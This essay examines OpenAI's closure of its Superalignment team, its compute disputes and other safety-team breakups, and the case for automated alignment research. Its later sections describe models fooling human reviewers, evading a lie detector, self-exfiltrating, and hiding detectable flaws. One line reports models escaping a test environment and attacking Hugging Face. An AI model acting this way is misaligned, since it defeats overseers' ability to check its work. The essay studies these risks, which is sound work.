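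A budget decision does express a judgment about a project, but the judgment is a comparison with other uses of the same chips. It depends on each project's chance of working, the value of its success, and the harm from delaying it. Suppose OpenAI's executives gave the Superalignment plan a one-in-three chance of working and thought its success would be worth more than any product. They could still have refused a request for chips in early 2024 if they thought a year's delay would do the plan little harm but would make ChatGPT lose its lead over competitors. An outsider who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the executives thought the plan was unlikely to work, thought its success would be worth little, or thought that delaying something else would do too much harm.

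### False, less urgent, or in the wrong place

The claim that OpenAI's leaders thought poorly of Superalignment could mean different things. They might have thought the approach would fail because nobody could build an automated alignment researcher or have good grounds to trust one. They might instead have thought that other work was more urgent, or that this work didn't belong in a separate team. Only the first judgment would be a reason to doubt the approach.

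There is very little evidence that OpenAI's leaders thought the approach was wrong. The company published no technical critique of it, but companies rarely explain publicly why their own research failed. The 2025 statement is stronger evidence, because in it OpenAI did explain how its views had changed, citing its early caution about releasing GPT-2 as an example of the old thinking. It could easily have added that automating alignment research had turned out to be a bad idea, but instead it endorsed the premise behind it.

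The timing also suggests that OpenAI's leaders weren't judging the team's results, if Kahn's sixth source is right that the shortage began before the team had any.

OpenAI did not, in any public account, tell the remaining researchers that their work had failed. It moved them to other teams, and Axios reported that it was also redistributing the team's work. Redistributing the work suggests that OpenAI had not rejected the method, since a company doesn't usually reassign the tasks of a project it expects to fail. Moving the researchers is little evidence either way, because OpenAI would have wanted to keep skilled machine learning researchers whatever it thought of their project.

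"Less urgent" fits the budget much better. If the reports of the team's small share of compute are right, OpenAI put other work first, and Leike complained that products were getting priority. The 2025 statement suggests how leaders could have held this view without thinking that AGI was far away. OpenAI expected AGI's transformative effects to begin within a few years. But if progress is continuous, each new system gives researchers some practice for the next, and a company can put off part of the work on superintelligence until it has better systems to study. Leike and Sutskever had set a four-year deadline because they didn't want to count on continuous progress.

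In the week after the closure, Salib considered whether the team had become unnecessary, either because OpenAI had solved the problem or because it had realized it would never build anything so dangerous. Salib found this implausible because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to prestigious jobs making AI more capable, and had no need to cling to an obsolete team. That is a good reason to believe they were sincere, but it doesn't show what Altman thought. Salib concluded that OpenAI had probably stopped taking safety seriously, but leaders who took superintelligence seriously and trusted another way of preparing for it could also have closed the team.

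The closest OpenAI came to stating a judgment was that a separate team was the wrong place for the work. It said in May 2024 that it was integrating the researchers more deeply, and it gave much the same explanation for a larger reorganization two years later. In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the company's safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president of research who already led alignment. *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) quotes Chen's memo to staff, in which he blamed faster training and shorter release cycles for "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen also wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

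Chen's reasons make sense for safety work on the next model, but they also point to a risk for long-range research. When releases come faster, people working close to the product have more urgent problems, and they can keep putting off questions about systems several years away. Leaders who only meant to move the research could have ended up postponing it.

### What happened to three other teams

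OpenAI has since closed or broken up several other groups with safety-related duties, which used different methods. If OpenAI's leaders had objected mainly to Superalignment's method, one might expect them to have kept those groups intact.

**AGI Readiness** worked on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. The Mendocino Voice reports that Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that it studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She said the team worried in particular about a few companies controlling most of the technology. This was mainly policy research, not the design of training methods. The team ended in October 2024, when Brundage, its senior adviser, resigned. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* reports that Brundage wanted greater freedom to publish, which explains his resignation but not why the team had to end with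 it.

Obsolete's *End of an Era* noted at the time that other teams absorbed the members. Fortune (2024) reported that part of the work went to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and Beebom adds that some projects went to a new group, Mission Alignment.

Campbell's testimony suggests that less of the work survived than "absorbed" implies. Members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, so she left. About half of her team also left, according to a Business Insider report that SarkariForms reprinted as *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Campbell was a witness for Musk, who had an interest in making OpenAI look careless, but she also testified that Musk's company probably had a worse approach to safety.

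The end-of-2024 date that The Mendocino Voice gave for Superalignment's closure probably applies only to Campbell's own team. Morris wrote on May 28, 2024, that OpenAI had already dissolved Superalignment. Business Insider's report on the same testimony says OpenAI eliminated both teams but gives no date.

**Mission Alignment** did a different job from Superalignment, although The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it Superalignment's successor. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI described Mission Alignment as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission and the effects of AI. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025) says that the team's head, Joshua Achiam, supported the company in "defining and evangelizing the mission". This work is closer to communication and internal policy than to research on how to train a model.

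Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on September 25, 2024. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had closed it and transferred its seven employees. The company told reporters that this was a routine reorganization of the kind that happens in a fast-moving company, and that the staff had moved to similar work elsewhere at OpenAI. Data Phoenix notes that it didn't say where. Achiam became "chief futurist". He apparently didn't take the closure as proof that OpenAI had given up on safety, since Miller (2026) lists him among the trial witnesses who disputed Musk's claim that it had. But he was still an OpenAI employee when he testified in May, and by July he had told colleagues that he was leaving.

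**Preparedness** tested OpenAI's models for catastrophic risks before release. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it up in 2023. OpenAI moved him to another research job in July 2024, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI broke up the team at the end of July 2026, though OpenAI disputes the breakup. Shortly before, the company's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brockman said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

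A spokesperson disputed the report, telling TNW that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. By this account, the work continued under separate specialists who shared a boss, a looser arrangement than a single team.

### Policy or low opinion?

Preparedness is the most useful of the three comparisons because the team did the work Altman and Brockman had asked for in their reply to Leike, testing actual models rigorously before people used them. The two men had also cited the Preparedness Framework, the company's written procedure for such tests, as a sign of progress. OpenAI later split up this team too, which is hard to explain if it closed Superalignment because it preferred work on current models to long-range plans. Even by OpenAI's account, Preparedness went through much the same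 kind of reorganization as Superalignment.

So these closures more likely had common causes than resulted from OpenAI separately finding fault with the methods of technical researchers, policy researchers, communicators and testers. OpenAI may have had a policy of placing safety work inside other teams. Or its leaders may have long had a low opinion of separate safety teams, perhaps because such teams slow down releases or criticize the company. These explanations are difficult to tell apart, because an executive who finds a safety team annoying can describe breaking it up as integrating safety work into other teams.

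Some of the evidence suggests an ordinary reorganization. OpenAI kept creating safety jobs while it closed teams. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* notes that it founded Mission Alignment in 2024 and hired a new head of preparedness in early 2026. The business side was changing quickly too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's top deputy within about a month in the summer of 2026. But replacing an executive is different from dissolving a team, and the same article mentions further departures from the safety and alignment teams.

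The less charitable explanation gets some support from what the separate teams lost. The Next Web reports that critics of the July 2026 merger argue that safety staff who report to research leaders have less leverage to delay or block a product. This objection applies most directly to Preparedness, because people who test a model need to be able to give its makers bad news. It applies less to Superalignment, whose purpose wasn't to decide whether a model could go on sale.

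The best way to choose between the two explanations would be to compare the staff and compute OpenAI gave each kind of work before and after the change. If neither fell, the reorganizations were probably what the company said they were. OpenAI hasn't published these figures for any of the teams. The later cases are also limited evidence about 2024, because McGrew and Murati, who took part in refusing the Superalignment team's requests, both left OpenAI that September. Chen's memo gives Chen's reasons in 2026, and McGrew's and Murati's reasons in 2024 may have been different.

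## How much a closure can reveal about a method

Only some reasons for ending a research project count against the research. If a company stops developing a drug because patients who took it did no better, the drug probably doesn't work, but if it stops because the lead scientist moved abroad, the decision isn't evidence about whether the drug works. The shortage of compute, the board crisis and the resignations at OpenAI look more like the second kind of reason. But an organization can have both kinds at once, and it may announce one while acting on the other.

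### Internal and external reasons

Research can end for internal reasons, which come from its results or prospects, or for external ones, which come from money, power or personnel. Historians of science have long used the two words in roughly this way, for the history of ideas and the social history around it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos drew the line differently in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1970). For him, internal history covers whatever a theory of good scientific reasoning can explain, and external history has to explain the rest. In the version published in his *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he wrote that no theory of scientific rationality will ever explain the disappearance of Mendelian genetics in Soviet Russia. The Soviet state had turned against the field for political reasons, while geneticists in other countries went on making discoveries.

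On this definition, two people can agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether a reason was internal. Some philosophers think scientists should give up a theory once an accepted observation contradicts it. They would need an external explanation, such as stubbornness, for a scientist who carries on. Lakatos thought that carrying on could be a rational defense of a promising research program. He considered a program progressive as long as it kept predicting new facts with some success, and degenerating if it only explained facts after they had been discovered by chance or by a rival program. He warned that there is no "instant" rationality in such judgments, because a program that lags badly can still recover.

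Lakatos had theories like Newton's in mind, so his standard applies only loosely to the Superalignment team's engineering plan. Still, ten months is very little time to find that a research program has hopelessly degenerated. If OpenAI's executives closed the team because of a disappointing early experiment, Lakatos would probably have called the decision hasty.

Lakatos counted some refusals of money as internal reasons. He thought a scientist may rationally stick with a degenerating program while being honest about its record, but that research foundations should refuse to fund it. A program that loses its funding this way ends for an internal reason, because its results led the foundations to refuse. OpenAI's refusals of compute could also be internal or external, and we can't tell which because the executives' reasons aren't public.

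The answer can also depend on the exact question. Nanay (2010), in *Rational Reconstruction Reconsidered*, defends a version of Lakatos's scheme and points out that explanations always involve a contrast. The resignations explain why OpenAI closed the team in May 2024 rather than later, but a low opinion of the research might explain why it closed the team instead of appointing a new leader. People who disagree about whether the reason was internal may have different contrasts in mind.

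### Accepting an approach and pursuing it

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Scientists accept a theory when they treat it as if it were true, for example by relying on it to decide whether a drug is safe to give to a volunteer. They pursue a theory when they choose to work on it. As Fischer (2025) explains in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, Laudan wanted to show how it could be rational to work on a new theory, which has usually passed fewer tests than its established rival. If scientists worked only on the theories they had most reason to accept, new ones would never get started. Laudan argued that it is rational to pursue a line of research that is solving problems faster than its rivals, even if it has solved fewer so far.

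OpenAI pursued the Superalignment approach but could not have accepted it in this sense, because nobody had built an automated alignment researcher that the company could rely on. The closure alone doesn't prove that OpenAI stopped pursuing the approach in May 2024. Even if the company did stop, it could have done so without changing its mind about whether the approach would work.

Laudan's criterion also wouldn't have helped the executives much, since a team in its first year has little track record from which to measure its rate of progress. Fischer notes that the criterion gives little guidance in choosing between new projects, because it is unclear how to measure the rate of progress or how much to weight each unsolved problem.

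Fischer suggests weighing three things when deciding whether an experiment is worth doing: how much people could learn from it, how likely it is to succeed, and what it would cost. If two experiments have the same expected gain in knowledge, the cheaper one is the better choice. This makes internal and external reasons harder to separate, because a sensible decision uses both the chance of success, which is internal, and the price of chips, which is external.

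Scientists who seem to be arguing about which theory is better are often arguing about which one to work on. Lichtenstein (2021) argues this in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, using examples from astronomy, geology and biology in which scientists disagreed about which theory would do best in the future or which questions mattered most. If OpenAI's leaders simply found other work more urgent than Superalignment, their decision fits this pattern.

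### The Superconducting Super Collider

In 1993, mainly for external reasons, the US Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas that had already cost more than $2 billion. According to Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, it would have smashed protons together at nearly three times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN later built near Geneva. Physicists later showed that the method was sound.

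The main complaint about the Superconducting Super Collider was its price. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993), written a week or so after the vote, recalled that early descriptions of the project put the cost at a little over $4 billion. By 1992, critics were calling it an $11 billion machine. Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* describes a later Energy Department report that found the initial estimates had left out about $500 million for detectors and $400 million for running the laboratory before it was finished. Managers had also never fully set up a system for tracking costs and schedules, so large overruns stayed hidden. Riordan's *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (2000) treats the end of the Cold War and Congress's desire to cut the deficit as an important part of the explanation too.

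Some critics also attacked the science. The Cato Institute's *Super Boondoggle*, which urged Congress to cancel the project, cited "increasing skepticism" about the project's scientific merit. An observer in 1993 could therefore have argued that Congress had heard doubts about the physics and voted accordingly, so the physics was probably poor.

That would have been a mistake. CERN's *Superconducting Super Collider project cancelled* records that the cancellation left the LHC as the only candidate for a new high-energy collider of this type. In July 2012, physicists announced that they had very likely found the Higgs boson there. The Higgs was the last missing piece of the Standard Model, the main theory of elementary particles. They found it by colliding protons at very high energy, as the Texas machine would have done.

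Fischer writes that physicists had no overwhelming consensus beforehand that a Higgs boson would be found, but had a strong consensus that ruling it out would also advance the field. They had good reason to search for the particle without yet accepting that it existed.

The discovery showed that the two machines' shared method was sound, but the Texas project might still have failed through bad management even with full funding. The comparison with OpenAI also has limits. Physicists had a long record of making discoveries with colliders, whereas nobody had ever aligned a superintelligent system by any method. Several of OpenAI's leaders also knew a great deal about machine learning, while members of Congress weren't experts in particle physics. The Super Collider is a well-known example partly because the story ended with a discovery. If CERN hadn't built its own collider, nobody would know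 whether the project Congress cancelled had been a good idea. The case shows that a sound method can lose its largest project for external reasons, but not how often that happens.

### OpenAI's two robotics teams

OpenAI has also closed a team and given a research reason for it. In 2019 its robotics researchers showed a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. The AI model controlling the hand was trained on 13,000 years of cumulative experience, and the best version succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. In October 2020 the company decided to end its robotics research. The decision became public in 2021, when Wojciech Zaremba, the cofounder who ran the team, mentioned it on a podcast.

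The transcript, Weights & Biases' *What could make AI conscious?*, gives a lack of data as the reason. The team had hoped to make a lot of progress using data its own systems generated and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Meanwhile, OpenAI's language models were improving quickly through pretraining, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of existing material before learning any particular task. Language models could learn from the enormous amount of text people had written, but robots had nothing comparable. Zaremba had come to think that pretraining could make a model capable with far fewer resources.

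This is an internal reason because it concerns the prospects of the research. Yet Zaremba said that he still believed "quite strongly" in the team's approach, and that a company devoted to robots would have carried on. OpenAI wanted to build AGI and thought other work would get it there sooner. The company's spokesperson told VentureBeat that other approaches led to faster progress. This reasoning is close to Laudan's test for pursuit. So even though OpenAI closed the team for a research reason, Zaremba, who closed it, hadn't rejected its method.

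VentureBeat suspected that money played a part too. Robotics is expensive, and OpenAI had recently taken a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, which wanted technology it could sell. The suspicion is reasonable, though VentureBeat had no inside evidence.

Later events give some support to Zaremba's explanation that OpenAI lacked data for its robotics work. The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots* reports that Altman later called the early work premature. OpenAI rebuilt a robotics team in 2024, and by January 2026 its humanoid robotics laboratory had roughly 100 people collecting data, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026).

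In November 2026, OpenAI disbanded the second team. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports the company's explanation that its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly. OpenAI moved the researchers to teams working on those models and said this would speed up robotics. Shao also mentions that OpenAI was under pressure to cut costs, so the explanation may be incomplete. But the models can do some robotic tasks, and they learned mostly from general data. Zaremba was right that data mattered so much. Pretraining has overtaken the first team's method of self-generated data and reinforcement learning, though the team's aim of building robots that learn is closer than it was in 2020.

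Someone who knew only that OpenAI had closed its robotics team in 2020 could have wrongly concluded, for instance, that robots can't learn to handle objects. Zaremba's stated reason was much more useful because it was specific enough for others to check against later work. A team can also close because of good results. By OpenAI's account, it closed the second team because the research was going well in another part of the company.

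OpenAI gave no comparable research reason for closing Superalignment. Since it had been willing to give one for robotics, its silence in 2024 is slight evidence that it didn't have one. The evidence is only slight because admitting that research on controlling superintelligence had failed would have worried many more people than admitting that a robotic hand needed more data.

### How often research stops because it failed

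Two or three cases can't show how often projects end for internal reasons. Medicine has better statistics, because researchers register their clinical trials and often record why they stopped them. *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* classified 367 trials that university medical centers in Germany and California had ended early. The recorded reason was scientific in 22% of cases and non-scientific in 66%, while the rest had no recorded reason or only a vague one. Almost half of all the trials ended because too few patients had enrolled.

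A separate analysis, *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, found that only 12.7% of the trials that stopped early had failed on efficacy or safety. Coincidental problems, such as the lead investigator moving away, were more common.

These percentages don't apply to AI companies, which have no patients to recruit. The people who run trials also report their own reasons for stopping, and some may prefer to blame recruitment. Enrollment can also be weak because of doubts about the treatment itself, which keep doctors from referring patients. But in medicine, at least, it would be wrong to assume that research that stops early has usually failed.

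### The argument in numbers

A calculation with invented numbers can help show how far the closure should lower someone's opinion of the Superalignment approach. Here, the approach counts as sound if it would work when competent people carried it out with the resources it needs. Suppose that before hearing of the closure, someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the approach is sound.

In the first hypothetical case, OpenAI has stable leadership and budgets, and closes teams mostly because their work disappointed. It might close 5% of teams with a sound approach and 30% of teams with an unsound one. Out of 1,000 teams, 300 have a sound approach, and OpenAI closes 15 of them. It also closes 210 of the 700 teams with an unsound approach. Only 15 of the 225 closed teams had a sound approach, so a closure lowers the estimated chance that a team's approach was sound from 30% to about 7%.

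The closure is strong evidence here because it is six times as probable if the approach is unsound as if it is sound. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 would mean the closure was equally probable either way and therefore not evidence.

Now suppose an attempt to remove the chief executive has failed, the team's most influential defender has lost his power, and both of the team's leaders have resigned. A team in this position will probably close whatever the quality of its work. Say the chance is 80% if the approach is sound and 90% if it isn't. OpenAI would then close 240 of the 300 teams with a sound approach and 630 of the 700 with an unsound one. Closure is only 1.125 times as likely for an unsound approach, so the estimated chance that the approach is sound falls only from 30% to about 28%.

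Statisticians call this effect explaining away. Suppose such shocks hit 30% of teams, regardless of their approach. A reader who knows about the closure but not the shock has to allow for both a calm company and one in crisis, and would put the chance that the approach was good at about 20%. Learning of the shock raises that estimate back to 28%. The shock is another likely cause of the closure, so the reader has less reason to blame bad research, though the shock itself is no sign that the approach was good.

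A critic could object that problems with the research may have contributed to the shock. Executives might be quicker to turn against a leader whose project is going badly, and a frustrated leader might be quicker to resign. Suppose a shock hits 40% of teams with an unsound approach and 30% of teams with a sound one. The shock is then also evidence of an unsound approach, and the ratio for the shock and the closure together is 1.5. The table shows all three calculations, using illustrative figures.

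| What the reader learns | Chance if sound | Chance if unsound | Likelihood ratio | Estimate falls from 30% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calm company closed the team | 5% | 30% | 6 | about 7% |
| The company closed the team after a shock unrelated to the research | 80% | 90% | 1.125 | about 28% |
| There was a shock, likelier for an unsound approach, and then a closure | 30% × 80% = 24% | 40% × 90% = 36% | 1.5 | about 22% |

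The critic's version is probably too harsh on the approach, because the quarrel behind the board crisis began before the team existed. Leike's resignation might have had more to do with how the work was going, although he gave other reasons.

People mainly dispute the 80%, the chance that OpenAI would have closed the team after the shock even if its approach was sound. Few would deny that the shock happened. Those who think the company's leaders were still judging research on its merits would put this chance lower. At 45%, with the other figures in the second row unchanged, the ratio is 2 and the estimate falls to about 18%. Those who think the team was doomed once Sutskever lost his influence might say 90%, and for them the closure is no evidence about the approach. OpenAI later broke up other safety teams that used quite different methods, which is a reason to choose a high figure.

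People also disagree about the starting figure of 30%, perhaps even more strongly. The closure can't help resolve that disagreement, so they would have to argue about the plan and the experiments.

### Research that never got its compute

By most reports, the Superalignment team didn't get the large amount of compute its approach needed. The parts of its plan that needed the most compute never had a proper test, so the lack of results from them isn't evidence about whether they would have worked. Similarly, doctors learn little about a drug from a clinical trial that stops because too few patients enrolled. Someone who gave those parts of the plan a 30% chance of working before the team closed should still give them about 30%. Smaller experiments can still test other parts of such a plan, and those results do count as evidence.

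This defense is easy to abuse, because supporters of any failing project could say it only needed more money. Lakatos allowed scientists to be stubborn, but he insisted that they keep a public record of how the rival programs were doing. For a research team, that would mean stating in advance how much compute a fair test requires and what result to expect. OpenAI's 2023 announcement didn't do this, which makes it harder for critics to say the approach failed or for supporters to say it was on track.

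An approach's need for enormous amounts of compute is also a reason not to pursue it, because even a sound approach won't help anyone if no company will ever pay to test it. But that need doesn't show whether the approach would work.

A project's launch should be interpreted as cautiously as its closure, because companies also start projects to recruit researchers, reassure the public or keep a valued scientist happy. OpenAI's July 2023 announcement and its pledge of compute therefore weren't necessarily an endorsement of the approach, even though they came from people who knew the field. Suppose, again with invented figures, that OpenAI would have launched the team with a probability of 60% if the approach was sound and 50% if it was unsound. The launch would then have raised a 30% estimate that the approach was sound to only about 34%. Anyone who treats the launch as stronger evidence than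 that, or the closure ten months later as a verdict on the approach, needs a reason to believe that OpenAI's leaders were judging the research when they made that decision.

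## The reasoning behind the plan and the objections to it

The closure is weak evidence about whether the approach was sound, so judging the approach requires looking at the argument for it. Leike made most of that argument before the Superalignment team existed. He wrote OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, defended it in a blog post that December, and discussed it on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP in July 2023. Nearly all the objections below had been published by then, ten months before the closure, and OpenAI's 2022 plan itself listed several of them as limitations.

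The argument has five steps:

1. People only need to align an AI researcher that is roughly as good as a human one.
2. It is easier to judge alignment research than to produce it.
3. AI assistants can help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone.
4. Independent checks on a model's behavior and internal workings can catch a model that has only learned to please its judges.
5. Many copies of a trusted AI researcher can then align the next, more capable system.

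Suppose OpenAI asks a model how to make its successor honest. The model proposes training the successor with a lie detector, a small program that reads the successor's internal activity and estimates whether it is lying. The successor loses points whenever the detector goes off. The model tries this in a small experiment and reports that lies fell by 95%. But it counted the lies with the same detector it had used in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the successor stopped lying or learned to lie without setting off the detector.

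### A researcher about as good as a person

Leike told Wiblin that he did not know how people could align a system vastly smarter than themselves, and that perhaps nobody alive could work it out. He thought aligning the next generation of models would be much easier. He described the automated researcher to Filan as a "minimal viable product for alignment", borrowing a startup term for the simplest version of a product worth having.

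The system would take over research task by task. Leike wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because if people do only 1% of the work, the same staff can produce 100 times as much research. He expected the rest of the field to automate ordinary machine learning tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment. His team would concentrate on tasks specific to alignment, such as working out which experiments would improve scalable oversight.

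OpenAI expected an automated researcher to be easier to align than a superintelligence because it needs human-level ability only in the relevant fields. Language models have also been trained on a lot of text about human values, and they don't start out pursuing goals of their own. Leike added in 2023 that OpenAI could accept a high "alignment tax", the usefulness a model loses when its developers make it safer, because an automated researcher "just has to be useful to us", whereas a chatbot that is much less capable than its rivals will lose customers.

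However, a system that can do alignment research may already be dangerous. OpenAI conceded in 2022 that this might be true of even the least capable models that could help, in which case it wouldn't get much help from its own systems. thezvi thought that a human-level alignment researcher would be an AGI, and that OpenAI would have to aim for a narrow range of capability, since a weaker system would be useless and a stronger one impossible to align. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, held a more extreme view. In a 2022 discussion of Leike's post *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment researcher, described it as the claim that any AI smart enough to help with alignment would inevitably be trying to kill people. Christiano didn't find this compelling and thought Yudkowsky had never really explained it.

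Leike replied that developers can measure the dangerous skills separately from the useful ones. He worried most about coherent lying and "self-exfiltration", in which a model gets past security and copies itself to other computers. He argued that people can use a model that is bad at both and good at research. He also thought the system wouldn't need long-term goals, because people could give it small tasks, such as suggesting a follow-up experiment to a paper, and combine the results.

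Filan pointed out that choosing the next experiment well requires some idea of the larger goal. Leike agreed, but said that people could put the larger goal in the instructions and still reward each suggestion as soon as a human had judged it. Training would then never reward the system for bringing about a result years later. This approach makes a dangerous long-term goal less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a program that combines thousands of small tasks to solve alignment in four years is, as a whole, pursuing a four-year goal. Leike said that which skills models acquire first as they grow was an empirical question, and in 2023 neither side had the evidence to settle it.

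### Judging research and producing it

The plan relies on people's judgments because those judgments train the model. If reviewers approve the lie-detector proposal, training will teach the model to write more proposals like it.

Leike (2022) wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation, and called this a very general principle. People can choose a good phone without being able to make one, and reviewing a paper takes much less effort than doing the research. A reviewer who could never have invented the lie-detector method might still think to ask how the experiment counted lies.

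John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objected in the 2022 discussion that training a model to write proposals that look good to reviewers also pushes it toward proposals that fool them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. Another participant illustrated the problem with invented numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ texts of a certain length would look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and only 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. A model that picks at random among the promising ones then has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of picking one that works, which is less than one in 10³⁰. The same participant argued that longer reviews would help, but not enough, and guessed that 2¹⁵⁰ bad proposals might survive even five years of Christiano's scrutiny.

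Christiano answered that the calculation would count against human researchers too, because most possible texts that would persuade a reader are wrong, whoever writes them. But people don't pick persuasive texts at random. He thought that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short, but that good work quickly becomes easier when the review is long and includes well-informed critics. Wentworth replied that human authors can examine how they reached a conclusion, and that an AI, which probably thinks very differently from people, could more easily fake reasoning that people find convincing.

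Leike joined the discussion and distinguished two claims. The stronger one is that people can tell good proposals from bad ones without AI help, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting good ones matters less, because a model can always write more. If the stronger claim were true, ordinary RLHF would be enough to train the automated researcher, but Leike thought the claim was unlikely. His plan needed only the weaker claim that, with AI help, people are better at judging proposals than at producing them.

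Wentworth made a different objection in March 2023, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*. He compared the humans in such a plan to a client who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The client knows too little to ask for something possible or to recognize a bad result. He also can't improve by trial and error, because he doesn't notice the errors. A later reviewer of the essay accepted much of this but thought Wentworth had neglected the main source of hope, that an idea is easier to understand than to invent. If that were mostly false, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else that they had.

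The history of cryptography gives some support to both sides. Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, pointed out that people trusted many ciphers that had hidden flaws. He guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning to recognize a good cipher. Christiano replied that it is still easier to recognize an attack on a cipher than to come up with one. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike acknowledged that evaluating work isn't always easier than producing it, since encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. But he claimed that evaluation is easier for academic research, including alignment research.

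Before the team existed, however, Jeffrey Ladish noted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* that alignment researchers disagreed about which research was good. thezvi was also unimpressed by Leike's example of peer review, in which two reviewers agree about 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. In the other 23% of cases, one of the two must be wrong, so at least 11.5% of all verdicts are wrong.

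The principle is more convincing for some kinds of alignment research than for others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who returned to Leike's proposal after the team closed, argues in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that people should be most optimistic about automating work they can check by experiment or formal proof. A reviewer can check the lie-detector proposal by experiment, counting the lies again with a different test. An argument that this sort of honesty would survive in a superintelligence is much harder to check. Carlsmith hopes that automated experimental work will help people automate such conceptual work too.

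### AI help for the judges

Scalable oversight was meant to provide the help that Leike's weaker claim depends on. The simplest version is a model that generates critiques. In the example, its critique might be that the experiment counted lies with the same detector used in training, and the reviewer would only have to check whether that is true. OpenAI had reported in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people find 50% more flaws, on average, in a summarization task.

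The team could repeat this process. Helping someone evaluate work is easier than doing the work, so people should be able to train an AI assistant to help with evaluation. The person and the assistant together can then train another AI to do a harder job, perhaps as a better assistant, and so on. Researchers call this recursive reward modeling.

Leike also had a way to test the assistants without an answer key, which matters because nobody has a list of correct answers to open alignment problems. A person or a model takes a piece of work and adds a subtle flaw. Judges see one of the two versions, chosen at random, and the researchers record how often they find the flaw with and without help. Next, the researchers train a copy of the model as a discriminator, whose only job is to tell the flawed version from the original. They compare its accuracy with how often the model's critiques mention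 the flaw:

discriminator-critique gap = discriminator's accuracy − critiques' accuracy

If the discriminator scores 90% and the critiques perform at the equivalent of 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points, which means the model can detect many flaws that it doesn't report. A small gap is reassuring, because a model that had planted a flaw would presumably be able to detect it, and another copy would then report it.

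The method assumes that training a discriminator brings out whatever the model has learned. Leike thought this was reasonable because such training can adjust the whole network at once. He imagined a simplified case in which a single neuron indicates whether a piece of code is bad. Each training example could rule out about half of the remaining candidate neurons, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Thirty would be enough for a billion neurons, since 2³⁰ is a little over a billion.

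But the gap only measures whether a model reports the flaws it can detect, and there may be flaws it can't detect. If nobody thinks of planting a flaw like the one in the lie-detector experiment, the discriminator won't learn to detect it, and the critic may miss it too. The gap could then be zero even though the flawed proposal passes. OpenAI listed a similar limitation in 2022, that AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant. Filan described how this might happen if people accidentally train a critic to write criticism that merely sounds good, then use it to train a system that is even better at sounding good.

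Leike called this a valid concern and one of the main things his team had to figure out. He wanted to measure the effect by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether scalable oversight flagged it. That is a reasonable experiment, but in July 2023 it was still a plan, and he didn't yet have an answer.

That month, Wei Dai raised the related problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a false conclusion rests on so many steps that even an honest AI critic can't find the wrong one. Leike replied that there had never been good reason to think these oversight methods would work for arbitrarily capable systems, and that he didn't expect the problem to block alignment research for a while. Christiano largely agreed, according to thezvi's collection of the exchange. He thought the methods would need major conceptual progress to scale indefinitely but saw little sign of a practical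 problem for modestly superhuman systems. They therefore disagreed with the pessimists about whether the methods would fail before or after an automated researcher became useful.

Even with good assistants, people can't look at everything that millions of copies of a model produce. Leike originally planned to check a random sample, so that the checked work would be representative of the rest. By 2023 his team was also studying generalization from easy tasks to hard ones. The researchers took existing problem sets, treated the problems a small model got right as the easy ones, and wanted to find out how to make a large model accurate on the whole set. If that worked, people could train a model to judge short proposals that they could verify and rely on it to judge long ones. The team came to study this question mainly through weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on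 a weaker supervisor's labels does better than the supervisor.

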